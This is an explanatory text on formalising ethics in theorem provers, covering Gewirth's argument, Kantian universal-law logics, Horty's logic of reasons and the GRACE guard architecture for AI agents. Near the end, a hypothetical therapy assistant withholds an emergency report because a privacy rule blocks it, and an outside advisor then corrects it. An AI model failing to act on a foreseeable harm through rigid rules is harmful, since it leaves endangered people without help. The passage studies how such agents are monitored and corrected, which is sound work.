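Take Ann's car from the first section. "Ann returns the car" becomes a function r that takes a world and gives true or false. It gives false for w0 and true for w1 and w2. Obligation becomes a function that takes r and gives another function of the same kind:

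O(r) = λw. ∀v (R(w, v) → r(v))

Here λw means "the function that takes a world w and returns the following", and R(w, v) means that v is acceptable from the standpoint of w. Under this definition, O(r) is true at w0, as in the table in the first section.

A prover can derive principle K and the necessitation rule from this definition, so neither has to be added separately. If R is serial, it can also derive the ban on conflicts. In *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) define a family of modal logics this way, each in a few lines, and the same provers and model finders work for all of them.

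Embedding a logic in higher-order logic has two drawbacks. Higher-order logic is undecidable, so a search may never end. Somebody also has to prove that the embedding is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

### Two kinds of "ought"

SDL would have been a risky choice for Gewirth's theory, since it produces contradictions in cases like Chisholm's. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used a logic of conditional obligation that José Carmo and Andrew Jones published in 2002. Instead of acceptable worlds, it has a function that takes a circumstance (a set of worlds) and gives everything obligatory in it. O(q | p) is true if q is obligatory in the circumstance made up of all the worlds where p is true.

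Each world also has a set of potential versions, which are the ways things could be, and a smaller set of open versions, which are the ways things can still turn out given what the agents have decided. This gives two unconditional obligations:

- O_ideal(p): p is obligatory given the potential versions, and false in at least one of them.
- O_actual(p): p is obligatory given the open versions, and false in at least one of them.

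Suppose Jones has firmly decided not to go to help his neighbours. He could have gone, so his ideal obligation is to go and tell them he is coming. Only worlds where he stays at home are still open, so his actual obligation is not to tell them. The two obligations use different operators and don't contradict each other. In *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report that their extended version of the logic also handles several variants of Chisholm's puzzle.

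In this logic, O(q | p) can be true only if p and q are both true in some world, and two obligations combine into one only if it is possible to meet both. O(p) and O(¬p) can therefore both be true without implying an obligation to do the impossible.

### What "I" adds

Gewirth's steps are in the first person, and he claims that each agent must accept them from their own standpoint. The sentence "I am here now" illustrates this kind of necessity, because it is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else.

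The philosopher David Kaplan built a logic for such sentences, in which truth depends on a context as well as a world. For Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, a context consists of a speaker and the world the speaker is in. A sentence is indexically valid if it is true in every context, at the world of that context. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use indexical validity for the claims that Gewirth says all agents must accept, and add an operator □ᴰ, where □ᴰp means that p is indexically valid. Since □ᴰp is about all contexts, it has the same truth value at every world.

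Indexical validity is weaker than truth in all worlds. Isabelle's model finder, Nitpick, confirmed this with a counterexample that has one context and two worlds.

### The axioms

Let FWB(a) mean that a has freedom and well-being, and let Needs(a, M, E) mean that a needs the property M to achieve E. An agent is anyone who acts on some purpose. ◇p means that p is true in some potential version of the world, and ◇ₐp that it is true in some open version. These are the main axioms, as Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, give them (the names are informal):

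- Agency: whoever is an agent in one context is an agent in all of them. Agent(a) → □ᴰAgent(a)
- Value: people value the purposes they act on. Acts(a, E) → Good(a, E)
- Means: if a purpose is good for me, so is having what I need to achieve it. Good(a, E) ∧ Needs(a, M, E) → Good(a, M(a))
- Seeking the good: anything possible is obligatory, given that it is good for someone in every context. ◇p → O(p | □ᴰGood(a, p))
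- Need: every purpose requires freedom and well-being. Needs(a, FWB, E)
- Contingency: people can have freedom and well-being, and can lack them. ◇FWB(a) and ◇¬FWB(a)
- Ought to be possible: if something ought to be so, it ought to be possible. O_ideal(p) → O_ideal(◇ₐp)
- Interference: somebody interferes with p exactly when p is no longer possible. ∃b Interferes(b, p) ↔ ¬◇ₐp

A right is then defined as a duty of non-interference:

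Right(a, M) = O_ideal(∀b ¬Interferes(b, M(a)))

The premises Value and Means are explicit in Gewirth's text. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add Agency, Seeking the good and Interference, and to replace the usual "ought implies can" with the axiom that whatever ought to be the case ought to be possible. Finding such unstated premises is one of the main benefits of a formal proof, because every step must follow from premises that have been stated.

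Some of the additions are stronger than they look. The Interference axiom, for example, implies that if an avalanche makes it impossible for Ann to be well, somebody has interfered with her well-being. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller assumed that this axiom holds in all worlds because, they report, the provers and model finders could neither prove nor refute the argument when the axiom was only indexically valid.

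### What the program proved

Nitpick found a model of all the axioms with one context, one individual and two worlds, so they are consistent. Two worlds are necessary because of Contingency. Earlier, when only the logic was in place, a second model finder, Nunchaku, had reported no model where Nitpick found one, so a failed search is weak evidence that no model exists.

The second half of the proof goes from good to right:

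1. □ᴰGood(a, FWB(a)). In every context, a's freedom and well-being are good for a.
2. O(FWB(a) | □ᴰGood(a, FWB(a))). From Seeking the good and Contingency.
3. O_ideal(FWB(a)). From lines 1 and 2. The Carmo–Jones logic allows this kind of factual detachment if the condition is settled and the obligation can be both met and violated.
4. O_ideal(◇ₐFWB(a)). From line 3, by the axiom about what ought to be possible.
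5. O_ideal(∀b ¬Interferes(b, FWB(a))). From line 4 and Interference.
6. Right(a, FWB). From line 5, by definition.

Automatic provers can find every step, and an ordinary laptop checks the whole proof in under a second.

The 2018 theorem is that, in every context, a speaker who is an agent has the right. Ann and Ben can each truly say "I have a right to freedom and well-being", but it doesn't follow that Ann must accept Ben's right. The 2019 theorem is that, in every context, every agent has the right. Together with the Agency axiom, which lets Ann recognise Ben as an agent, this gives Gewirth's conclusion.

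The program established that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that any axiom is true, so someone who rejects an axiom can still accept every inference in the proof. Under the theorem, the right exists in every context. Gewirth argued instead that every agent must claim the right, but the formal language has no operator for claiming or judging.

### An idle premise

The proof has a more surprising weakness. Gewirth's argument starts with "I act for some purpose", but the formal proof doesn't need this premise. Line 1 follows without it:

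1. ◇FWB(a). From Contingency.
2. O(FWB(a) | □ᴰGood(a, FWB(a))). From Seeking the good.
3. □ᴰGood(a, FWB(a)) is true in some world, because in the Carmo–Jones logic nothing is obligatory under a condition that is never true.
4. □ᴰGood(a, FWB(a)) is true in every world, because sentences with □ᴰ do not vary between worlds.

The published script, *Theory GewirthArgument*, relies on the same combination. To show that some purpose is good, it uses Contingency, Seeking the good and this feature of the logic, but not the earlier line that my purpose E is good. So every individual has the right, including those who never act.

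These four steps don't depend on what freedom and well-being are. If we start from ◇¬FWB(a) instead, we can derive that *lacking* freedom and well-being is good for everyone, and the rest of the proof gives everyone a right to lack them. The model finder could not have detected this problem, because the axioms are consistent. The Carmo–Jones logic was chosen partly because it tolerates conflicting obligations, and here that keeps the mistake from showing up as a contradiction.

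The problem arises because Seeking the good requires p to be possible but doesn't require its own condition to be possible. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller included □ᴰ to keep the axiom weak, so that only things an agent values almost by definition would become obligatory. But as written, the axiom makes everything possible count as valuable almost by definition.

A small change repairs it. Suppose the axiom applies only to things that are in fact good in every context:

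◇p ∧ □ᴰGood(a, p) → O(p | □ᴰGood(a, p))

Line 1 now follows from premises about action. If Ann acts in one context, Agency implies that she acts on some purpose in every context. Value implies that this purpose is good for her, and Need and Means imply that her freedom and well-being are too. The rest of the proof is unchanged. A right to lack freedom and well-being no longer follows, since no axiom makes their absence good in every context. Gewirth's argument can therefore be valid in this framework, but the published axioms do not represent it well.

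### Needing something and having a right to it

Many critics reject the move from step 4 to step 5. For example, a burglar needs an unlocked window, and may value it highly, but he has no right to one. Gewirth's defenders answer that people need freedom and well-being for every purpose, and so can't treat them as optional. Critics can accept this and still deny that a right follows. Ann may be unable to stop wanting her freedom, and may fight anyone who threatens it, while holding that nobody has a duty to leave her alone and that she has no such duty to others.

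In the formal proof, this step depends on the axiom "Seeking the good", the only one that leads from what someone values to what ought to be. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the obligation as instrumental, which suggests advice such as "if Ann values her freedom, she ought to pursue it". They call the axiom the weakest implicit premise they could find that makes the argument work.

But advice to Ann does not create duties for Ben, which the proof needs. The proof gets them because the obligation operator does not specify whose obligation it is. In the script's comments, one line reads, under a condition, "I ought to pursue my FWB", and the next describes an "other-directed" obligation, although the only step between them is detachment. O_ideal(FWB(a)) means "it ought to be that Ann has freedom and well-being". Once we grant that, it is natural to conclude that nobody ought to prevent it.

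STIT logic would make the issue explicit. "Ann ought to see to it that she is free" does not imply "Ben ought to see to it that he does not interfere", so deriving the second from the first would require an axiom connecting them, and critics would know which assumption to attack. Benzmüller and colleagues mention a version in STIT logic as future work.

### Does an "ought" come from an "is"?

David Hume complained that moralists move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Gewirth's argument seems to explain it, since it begins with the fact that somebody acts. In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) say that Gewirth's approach offers a solution to Hume's problem, and they point to a critical discussion from 1984.

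Two axioms of the formal proof, "Seeking the good" and the one about what ought to be possible, already contain an obligation operator, so the proof does not derive an "ought" from an "is". None of the other axioms concerns what anyone ought to do.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller present these axioms as merely spelling out what words mean, so that the only real premise is that somebody acts. But the proof needs both Value and Seeking the good to be true in the same sense of "good". If "good for Ann" just means that Ann values something, the Value axiom is plausible, but it is hardly part of the meaning of "values" that what Ann values ought to come about. If "good" means "worth bringing about", Seeking the good is plausible, but Value is doubtful because people act on worthless purposes every day. The program can check only that the two axioms contain the same symbol, not that the symbol has the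 same meaning in both.

Kornai and colleagues propose basing the safety of advanced AI on Gewirth's principle instead of on human values. They expect AI systems to become more rational over time, and they think a rational agent cannot deny the principle without contradiction. They plan to start with systems confined to proving theorems. But a perfectly logical system could reject Seeking the good, and the proof would then give it no reason to respect anybody's rights. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that the merits of their own work do not depend on the proposal.

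### Developing logic, theory and examples together

The work on Gewirth was a test case for LogiKEy, a method that Benzmüller and colleagues designed for building moral and legal theories that a computer can reason with. It has three layers on top of higher-order logic:

- the logic, such as SDL or the Carmo–Jones system;
- the moral or legal theory, such as Gewirth's axioms;
- the applications and examples.

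In LogiKEy, a bad result in an example can lead researchers to change the theory or even the logic, which they would usually keep fixed. In the data-protection case from the first section, for example, replacing SDL with a logic of conditional obligation removed the contradiction. The work on Gewirth began at the second layer, with his theory. It needed quantifiers, contexts and conditional obligations, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller extended the Carmo–Jones logic to include them. A later section treats such revisions as a way of interpreting a text.

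Embeddings make it easy to change the logic, since a new logic requires new definitions rather than a new program. They have also exposed errors that people had missed. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto recount that a prover showed Kurt Gödel's original axioms for the existence of God to be inconsistent. As the case of Gewirth shows, though, a theory can pass its consistency checks and still have absurd consequences, such as a right to be unfree, and someone has to think of testing for them.

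### The wording of the EU AI Act

A recent application concerns the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, examined which kinds of logic are needed to represent the Act's text. "Shall" usually marks an obligation, "shall not" a prohibition and "may" a permission. The Act also contains contrary-to-duty obligations, duties of particular parties such as providers and importers, references to what people believe, time limits, exceptions and vague terms, and it often combines several of these in one sentence.

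The simpler parts worked well. Lawniczak encoded part of Article 5, which bans practices such as manipulating people with subliminal techniques, and described a sample AI system. The prover derived that the system was prohibited. When the description omitted some relevant facts, Nitpick found a counterexample. The Carmo–Jones logic also handled the rule that providers of high-risk systems must meet certain requirements and must take corrective action if a system does not meet them.

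Lawniczak departed from the Act's text to fit it into Chisholm's pattern. The pattern includes a sentence about what to do if the first duty is met, so the formalisation adds that a provider whose system complies *must not* take corrective action. The Act doesn't say this, and Lawniczak reports a suggestion that "need not" would be more appropriate. The Act's duty to correct also applies to providers who "consider or have reason to consider" that a system does not conform, whereas the encoded duty depends on whether the system actually complies. A provider with good reason to suspect a system that in fact complies therefore has a duty to correct it under the Act but not in the formalisation.

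Duties of particular parties were the hardest to handle. Lawniczak embedded a STIT logic with time and obligation, and the provers confirmed most of its axioms. Nitpick, which searches only for finite models, found none, presumably because the logic has only infinite ones. One way of adding agents to the Carmo–Jones logic used a separate obligation operator for each type of agent. Contrary-to-duty rules then worked and Nitpick found models with up to two worlds, but the language could not single out a subgroup, such as importers with some further characteristic. A single operator that takes the agent as an input could do this, but it had difficulty with contrary-to-duty rules, and Nitpick found no model with more than one world.

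## Kant's universal law and the false promise

Gewirth tried to derive rights from what every agent must accept. Immanuel Kant had made a similar attempt in 1785, with a test for what he called maxims, the principles on which people act. His Formula of Universal Law requires people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will to become universal laws.

In Kant's best-known example, a man needs money and considers borrowing it with a promise to repay, knowing that he never will. To test his maxim, the man must imagine a world in which everybody who needs money does this. Nobody there would believe such a promise, so Kant concludes that the man can't will his maxim as a universal law without contradiction, and that the false promise is wrong.

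This is a different question from whether the man would like to live in such a world. John Stuart Mill thought Kant had shown only that the man would not, which would make the test a kind of utilitarianism. Kant's defenders have to find an actual contradiction, and they disagree about what contradicts what.

### Three kinds of contradiction

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, distinguishes three readings:

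- Logical: the action would be impossible in the imagined world. The practice of promising would have died out, so nobody could make a promise, true or false.
- Teleological: the maxim conflicts with a natural purpose or with a harmony of human purposes. Promises exist to create trust, and universal false promising would make them useless for that.
- Practical: the action would no longer achieve the agent's own purpose. The promise would not get the man his money.

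The three readings give the same result for the false promise but not for violence. Suppose a mother kills any child of hers that cries a lot at night, so that she can sleep. Killing doesn't depend on a practice that could die out, and a world in which all mothers do this is horrible but conceivable, so there is no contradiction on the logical reading. On the teleological reading, one can condemn violent acts, for instance by arguing that suicide perverts an instinct whose purpose is to preserve life. But a person who wants to die can answer that they don't care whether the instinct works.

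Korsgaard prefers the practical reading because it relies only on a purpose the agent already has. The mother wants to sleep, but in the imagined world her own mother might have killed her as a baby. Korsgaard admits that this reading can't handle every case, because killing for revenge still achieves revenge if everybody does it.

Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, emphasises Kant's words "at the same time". On this account, the contradiction is between willing the maxim as one's own principle and willing it as a law for everyone. The first of the two formal systems below has this structure, although it is meant to express the practical reading.

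### A logic of willing

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. Its purpose is to let a program judge actions without a list of forbidden ones. A program with a rule against causing harm would condemn a surgeon for cutting a patient, unless somebody had thought of adding an exception. Olson's logic evaluates an action together with its purpose, using four operators:

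- Does(a, b): agent a does action b. An omission is ¬Does(a, b).
- Causes(p, q): p causes q, where p says that somebody does or omits something.
- Wills(a, p): agent a wills that p.
- For(p, q): p is done in order to achieve q. This is the form of a maxim.

"Permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory" apply to maxims, so the same action can be permissible for one purpose and impermissible for another. Six rules give the operators their meaning:

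| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Causes(p, q) | p → q |
| R2 | Wills(a, p) | ¬Wills(a, ¬p) |
| R3 | p → q | Wills(a, p) → Wills(a, q) |
| R4 | no premise | willing requires certain facts, such as Wills(a, p) → Alive(a) |
| R5 | For(p, q) | p, and Wills(a, q) for the agent a who acts |
| R6 | For(p, q) | Causes(p, q) |

Some of these rules are too strong when combined. If Ann studies in order to pass an exam, R5 implies that she studies, R6 implies that her studying causes her to pass, and R1 implies that she passes. In this logic, nobody ever acts for a purpose and fails to achieve it. Olson justifies R6 by saying that a rational agent must *take* the action to be a cause of the purpose. That is a claim about what the agent believes, and the logic has no operator for belief.

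To turn a maxim into a universal law, Olson replaces every name with a variable. The law then says that anyone who wills the purpose does the action. The agent and everything named in the purpose get "for all", and anything named only in the action gets "there is". Karli, for example, wants to travel and considers making a false promise to her friend Jan. Her maxim is

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

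and the corresponding law is

∀x (Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y)))

Under this law, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The test assumes that Karli wills both this law and her maxim. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible; otherwise it is permissible. A theorem prover can find a contradiction but can't always confirm that there is none, so it is better at showing that a maxim is impermissible than at showing that it is permissible.

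### Karli's promise

The proof needs three background facts:

- Somebody other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- A promise to repay gets someone travel money only if the other person believes it.
- People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

It then runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law. Somebody else wants travel money, so she wills a world in which somebody makes a false promise.
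2. By the third fact, she wills that nobody believes promises to repay.
3. By the second fact, she wills that such promises do not get anyone travel money. False promises are a kind of promise, so she wills that hers does not work.
4. She also wills her maxim. By R6 and R3, she wills that her false promise does get her the money.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other by R2, so the maxim is impermissible.

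The third background fact is false, because people make false promises every day and lenders still lend. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few".

This fact is so strong that it also makes the universal law superfluous. By R5, Karli's maxim already implies that she makes a false promise. The third fact then implies that nobody believes promises, and the second that hers does not work, which contradicts R6. So willing the maxim is contradictory whatever anyone else does. The proof shows that false promises never work, whereas Kant's point was that they would stop working if everyone relied on them.

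A weaker assumption, closer to Kant, is that if everyone who wants travel money makes false promises, nobody believes promises to repay. A contradiction then arises only when Karli wills the law as well as her maxim, and the ordinary quantifiers are enough to state it.

### Murder and refusing to help

Olson's other two proofs have the same structure:

| Maxim | Background facts | What Karli wills |
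|---|---|---|
| Murder the other candidate to be hired over them and hold the job securely | Murder achieves this only if nobody murders you. Somebody else wills to be hired over Karli for this job. | That murdering her rival does and does not secure the job |
| Never help anyone, to have time for leisure | Everyone wills to have leisure time. Nobody stays alive without help from somebody else. | That she is and is not alive |

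In the murder case, as in the false promise, the contradiction concerns the purpose in the maxim. Kantians call this a contradiction in conception and derive strict duties from it, such as never to murder. The contradiction in the last case concerns being alive, which all willing requires. It gives a wider duty, to help some people some of the time.

Kant thought that a world without help was conceivable. Kleingeld suggests that he imagined only adults in it, whereas Olson counts feeding infants as help.

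The duty to help also has an odd purpose in this formalisation. Olson defines doing p for q as obligatory if *omitting* p for q is impermissible, so Karli ought to help somebody *in order to have time for leisure*. Olson reads this as "Karli must help somebody", but that leaves out the purpose, which is part of the formula and is what the logic is designed to evaluate.

The background facts describe what people want, need and believe, not what is right or wrong. This supports Olson's claim that the proofs do not rely on built-in moral intuitions. But whoever supplies the facts also chooses which ones to include, and that choice can determine the verdict.

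Olson argues, without giving a formal proof, that the surgeon's maxim passes because cutting a willing patient would still save the patient's life in the imagined world. But Olson's transformation produces the universal law that everyone who wills a patient's survival cuts that patient, and this presumably includes the patient's mother. If we add that an operation fails when the patient's relatives join in, the surgeon's maxim becomes impermissible in the same way as the murder. The natural solution is to restrict the maxim to trained surgeons, but Olson's maxims cannot include the circumstances of an action.

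### What nobody can will

All three proofs depend on R3, which Olson describes as the principle that anyone who wills something wills everything it *entails*. This suggests that R3 applies only if p → q is a theorem, just as the rule of necessitation in SDL applies only to theorems. But R3 as stated has no such restriction, and the proofs apply it to conditionals that hold only because of background facts.

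Without the restriction, the rule has a disastrous consequence. Let k stand for Karli and m for "Karli has travel money", which is currently false.

1. ¬m. Premise.
2. m → ¬m. From line 1, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
3. Wills(k, m) → Wills(k, ¬m). From line 2, by R3.
4. Wills(k, m). Assumption.
5. Wills(k, ¬m). From lines 3 and 4, by modus ponens.
6. ¬Wills(k, ¬m). From line 4, by R2.
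7. ¬Wills(k, m). Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so the assumption in line 4 is false.

So Karli can't will to have money that she does not have, and in general nobody can will anything that is false. Conversely, if q is true, p → q is true for any p, so anyone who wills anything at all wills every true sentence. For such a person, willing something is equivalent to its being true.

As a result, the moral test makes anything an agent is not already doing impermissible. Suppose the facts include that the surgeon is not operating. By R5, "the surgeon operates in order to save the patient" is then false, so the surgeon can't will it. But the test starts by assuming that the surgeon does will it. This is a contradiction, so operating is impermissible.

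Restricting R3 to theorems blocks the derivation at line 3, but it also blocks Olson's three proofs. It is not a theorem that people stop believing promises when others break them, so Karli could will the universal law without willing this result. One repair is to assume that she wills the conjunction of the law and the background facts. The contradiction then returns, because it is a theorem that if the law and the facts all hold, her promise does not work. But Karli would also have to will that other people want travel money, which is as strange as the nurse in Ramírez Abarca's logic intending that it be Tuesday. A separate operator for what Karli takes as given in the imagined world would be more natural.

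### An earlier version in Isabelle

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, had already formalised the practical reading. Singh added the Formula of Universal Law as an axiom to an embedding of the Carmo–Jones logic, the system used for Gewirth's argument. A maxim here has three parts, a circumstance C, an act A and a goal G. An example is "When I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money." The main definitions are:

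- A person wills a maxim if they do A whenever C is true.
- The maxim is effective for a person if G is true exactly when they will it.
- It is not universalisable if it is ineffective whenever everybody wills it.
- It is well formed if C does not already contain A or G.

Under the axiom, a well-formed maxim is prohibited if it is not universalisable. Singh added the requirement that the maxim be well-formed after discovering that the axiom was inconsistent without it. This requirement is meant to exclude maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". Singh counts this as a philosophical discovery made with the help of the program, since such a maxim can't guide anyone's actions.

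Singh also tested the formalisation against eight requirements drawn from moral intuition and the literature on Kant:

- The axiom adds something to the underlying logic.
- Obligations are the same for everyone.
- Obligations never contradict each other.
- A duty to do two things is equivalent to a duty to do each.
- Acts that cannot be universalised are prohibited.
- The system represents maxims, not just acts.
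- It can prohibit acts that depend on a convention, such as false promises.
- It can prohibit natural acts, such as murder.

The Carmo–Jones logic on its own met none of the eight criteria. Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation, on which an act permissible for one person is permissible for all, met the first two, and Singh's met all eight.

Singh also reports three applications. The program proved that lying is prohibited, because nobody would believe a statement that everyone lies about, and that joking is permissible, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. It also proved that one may lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for a victim. This follows Korsgaard's argument that the murderer must be hiding his intentions, so the maxim is one of lying to a liar.

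The published definitions do not support these results. Well-formedness is written as ¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A), and the axiom applies to maxims that satisfy this in every world. A conditional is false only if its first part is true and its second part false, so for a well-formed maxim, C is true and both A and G are false in every world. The agent never does the act, and there is no world in which everybody wills the maxim. It is then trivially true that the maxim is ineffective whenever everybody wills it, so the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim, whatever it is about.

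The printed proof about lying is consistent with this diagnosis. Its steps cite the form of the maxim and its circumstances, but not the definition of a lie or the assumption about trust. The proof about joking also assumes a well-formed maxim. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", that proof's assumptions contradict the axiom, so anything follows from the assumptions and the axiom together.

Singh used the model finder Nitpick to check that the axiom is consistent, but this could not reveal the mistake, since prohibiting every well-formed maxim *is* consistent. The eight requirements didn't reveal it either, because none requires that some harmless action be permissible. The definition is easy to correct. It should say that C guarantees neither A nor G, meaning that there is a world where C is true and A is false, and a world where C is true and G is false. This change would require rerunning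 all the proofs and tests.

### People as means and as ends

Kant also gave other versions of his principle, including the Formula of Humanity, under which people must never treat anyone merely as a means, but always also as an end. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, express it with causal models like those in the section on shared outcomes. They add a list of each action's goals and a list of what affects whom, positively or negatively.

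A person is treated as an end if at least one goal of the action affects them positively and none affects them negatively. Lindner and Bentzen define being treated as a means in two ways. On the narrower definition, a person is treated as a means if something the action brings about affects them and also causes one of the goals. On the wider one, they are treated as a means if any direct consequence of the action affects them. An action is permitted if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

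If Bob borrows $100 from Alice and intends to keep it, he treats her as a means under both definitions, and his goal harms her, so the action is forbidden. The definitions give different results when someone can save several people by switching a trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. The narrower definition permits switching because that person's death does not help to save the others, while the wider definition forbids it.

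The principle is very demanding. Under it, Bob acts wrongly if he gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia, even though everyone is happier. Anyone who takes a taxi must count the driver's earnings among their goals. But the principle permits Bob to let Alice drown, since he is not using her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a second principle, which requires choosing the permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. They found no way to represent Kant's duty to develop one's talents.

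Here the moral judgement is explicit in the list of who is affected and how. Olson criticises the notion of being affected as informal and subjective.

### Describing the action

In the murder example, Karli's purpose is to be hired *and to hold the job securely*. The security condition comes from Korsgaard, who notes that the test yields no contradiction if the purpose is just to have the rival dead, because killing achieves that however many people do it. She defends the condition by arguing that wanting something includes wanting to be secure in having it. This is plausible for a job, but somebody must then interpret the purpose before the test can work.

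The description of the action matters just as much. Olson points out that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" also describes the murder, and that her maxim might pass under that description. The background facts are about murder, so they do not apply to an action described in other terms.

Lindner and Bentzen's system has the same weakness. They consider a case in which Bob, who is in great pain, wants to kill himself. They enter his goal as being dead, which does not benefit him, so their definitions forbid the action. If they had entered the goal as being free of pain and marked that as good for Bob, the same definitions would permit the action. They would reply that someone who no longer exists can't benefit, but that is a philosophical argument about what to put into the model.

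People can also tailor the description in a maxim until it passes the universal law test. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". If only people called John Doe do this, others will still be believed and the lie will usually work. To reject this maxim because a name is morally irrelevant, the system needs an account of which circumstances are relevant. Singh leaves this to future work, perhaps using rules of thumb or machine learning.

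Leaving out a relevant circumstance can be as bad as adding an irrelevant one. Some critics of Kant worry that "When I am a man, I will marry a man" fails the test, because humanity would die out if all men did so. Singh reports that Kantians often replace it with "When I love a man, I will marry him", which passes.

Olson tries to prevent tailoring by leaving circumstances out of maxims and replacing names with variables, so John Doe gains nothing from his name. But an agent can still tailor the purpose. Suppose Karli wants money to attend a congress of left-handed saxophonists, and nobody else wants to go. The law that everyone with this purpose makes false promises then applies only to her. Lenders have no reason to become suspicious, and her maxim passes under the weaker assumption about trust. Leaving out circumstances therefore doesn't stop tailoring, and it also removes the information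 that distinguishes the surgeon from the patient's mother.

Sanwoolu proposes using Kant's test to guide AI systems, and treats the lack of instructions for forming maxims as one of two major objections. Olson assumes that the maxims are properly specified, but concedes that choosing the right description probably still requires moral judgement.

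## Correcting a formal theory with judgements about cases

Gewirth and Kant start from a principle and derive verdicts about cases. One can also use cases to correct rules, by giving a program a few rules, watching what it does, and changing the rules whenever somebody has a good objection. This requires a logic in which a new rule can override an old one without contradicting it. John Horty, whose theory of what agents ought to do was discussed in the section on agency, developed such a logic around the notion of a reason.

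### Lunch with Emma

Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, describe a simple conflict between two reasons. You have promised to meet Emma for lunch, and on the way you see your friend Max drowning in a canal. If you rescue him, you will miss lunch. Nearly everyone would say you ought to rescue him, and the logic should explain how the two reasons lead to that answer.

Horty's theory contains facts, default rules and a priority ordering of the rules. The facts here are that you promised, that Max is drowning, and that you can't both meet Emma and rescue Max. There are two default rules:

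- Promise: if you have promised to meet Emma, meet her.
- Rescue: if Max is drowning, rescue him.

Rescue has priority over Promise. The "if" part of a rule is the reason, and the rest is what that reason supports. Like the norms of input/output logic, the rules are neither true nor false.

To work out what you ought to do, pick a set of rules to act on and classify every rule relative to that set:

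- A rule is *triggered* if its "if" part follows from the facts and the conclusions of the chosen rules.
- It is *conflicted* if the facts and those conclusions imply the opposite of what it supports.
- It is *defeated* if some triggered rule with higher priority supports something incompatible with it, given the facts.
- It is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

The chosen set is stable if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it. There are four sets to try:

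| Rules acted on | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | both | neither | Promise | Rescue | no |
| Promise | both | Rescue | Promise | none | no |
| Rescue | both | Promise | Promise | Rescue | yes |
| both | both | both | Promise | none | no |

Only the set containing just Rescue is stable, so you ought to rescue Max. The promise is still triggered, so the theory records that you had a reason to go to lunch, which SDL cannot express.

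Without a priority there can be several stable sets. Nair and Horty imagine that you have promised a private dinner tonight to each of two identical twins. Each promise then gives a stable set. As with Steen's program for the German court case, a cautious user would conclude only what both sets support, that you ought to dine with one twin or the other.

A reason can also lose its force without a stronger reason against it. If Emma releases you from your promise, she removes your reason to go to lunch without giving you a reason to avoid it. Horty represents this with rules whose conclusion is that another rule is excluded, and an excluded rule is not triggered. These excluding rules can also be excluded. If the message releasing you turns out to be a prank by somebody who borrowed Emma's phone, the promise counts again.

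Priorities have many sources. A colonel's order overrides a major's, and information about penguins overrides information about birds in general. Horty's paper *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) also covers cases in which reasoning with default rules itself determines the priorities.

### A therapy assistant that did nothing

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, use Horty's logic to control an AI agent. GRACE is a structure built around an existing agent, such as a language model, and has three modules:

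- The moral module applies default rules to the situation and determines which types of action are permitted.
- The decision-making module contains the original agent and chooses a concrete action that serves its task.
- The guard blocks that action if it does not fit a permitted type.

When the agent does something wrong, a moral advisor outside the system states what the agent should have done and why. The advisor may be a user, a committee or some other authority.

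GRACE's moral module uses types of action because people have reasons to "protect privacy" or "report a risk", not to produce a particular string of text or dial a particular number. Designers have to write a formula for each type, and the guard has to check whether a given phone call satisfies it. This raises again the problem of how to describe an action, which caused trouble for Kant's test.

The running example is an imaginary therapy assistant. (Jahn and colleagues stress that they are not recommending one.) It starts with two rules, in which X can stand for different things:

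- Privacy: if X is sensitive data, protect X.
- Wishes: if the patient explicitly wishes X, follow that wish. This has priority over Privacy.

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The assistant then gets it wrong, and the correction works as follows:

1. The moral module classifies the patient's location as sensitive data, which triggers Privacy. The patient has not expressed a wish, so the only permitted type of action is protecting the location.
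2. An effective emergency call would disclose the location, so the decision-making module does nothing.
3. The guard confirms that doing nothing discloses no data and lets it pass.
4. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the danger, because it was foreseeable. The feedback consists of the action taken, the type of action expected and the reason.
5. The moral module checks whether reporting was among the permitted types. If it had been, the fault would lie with the other two modules. It was not, so the rules have to change.
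6. The moral module adds a rule, Report: if harm X is foreseeable, report X. It gives this rule priority over every rule that was triggered in the case, which here means only Privacy.

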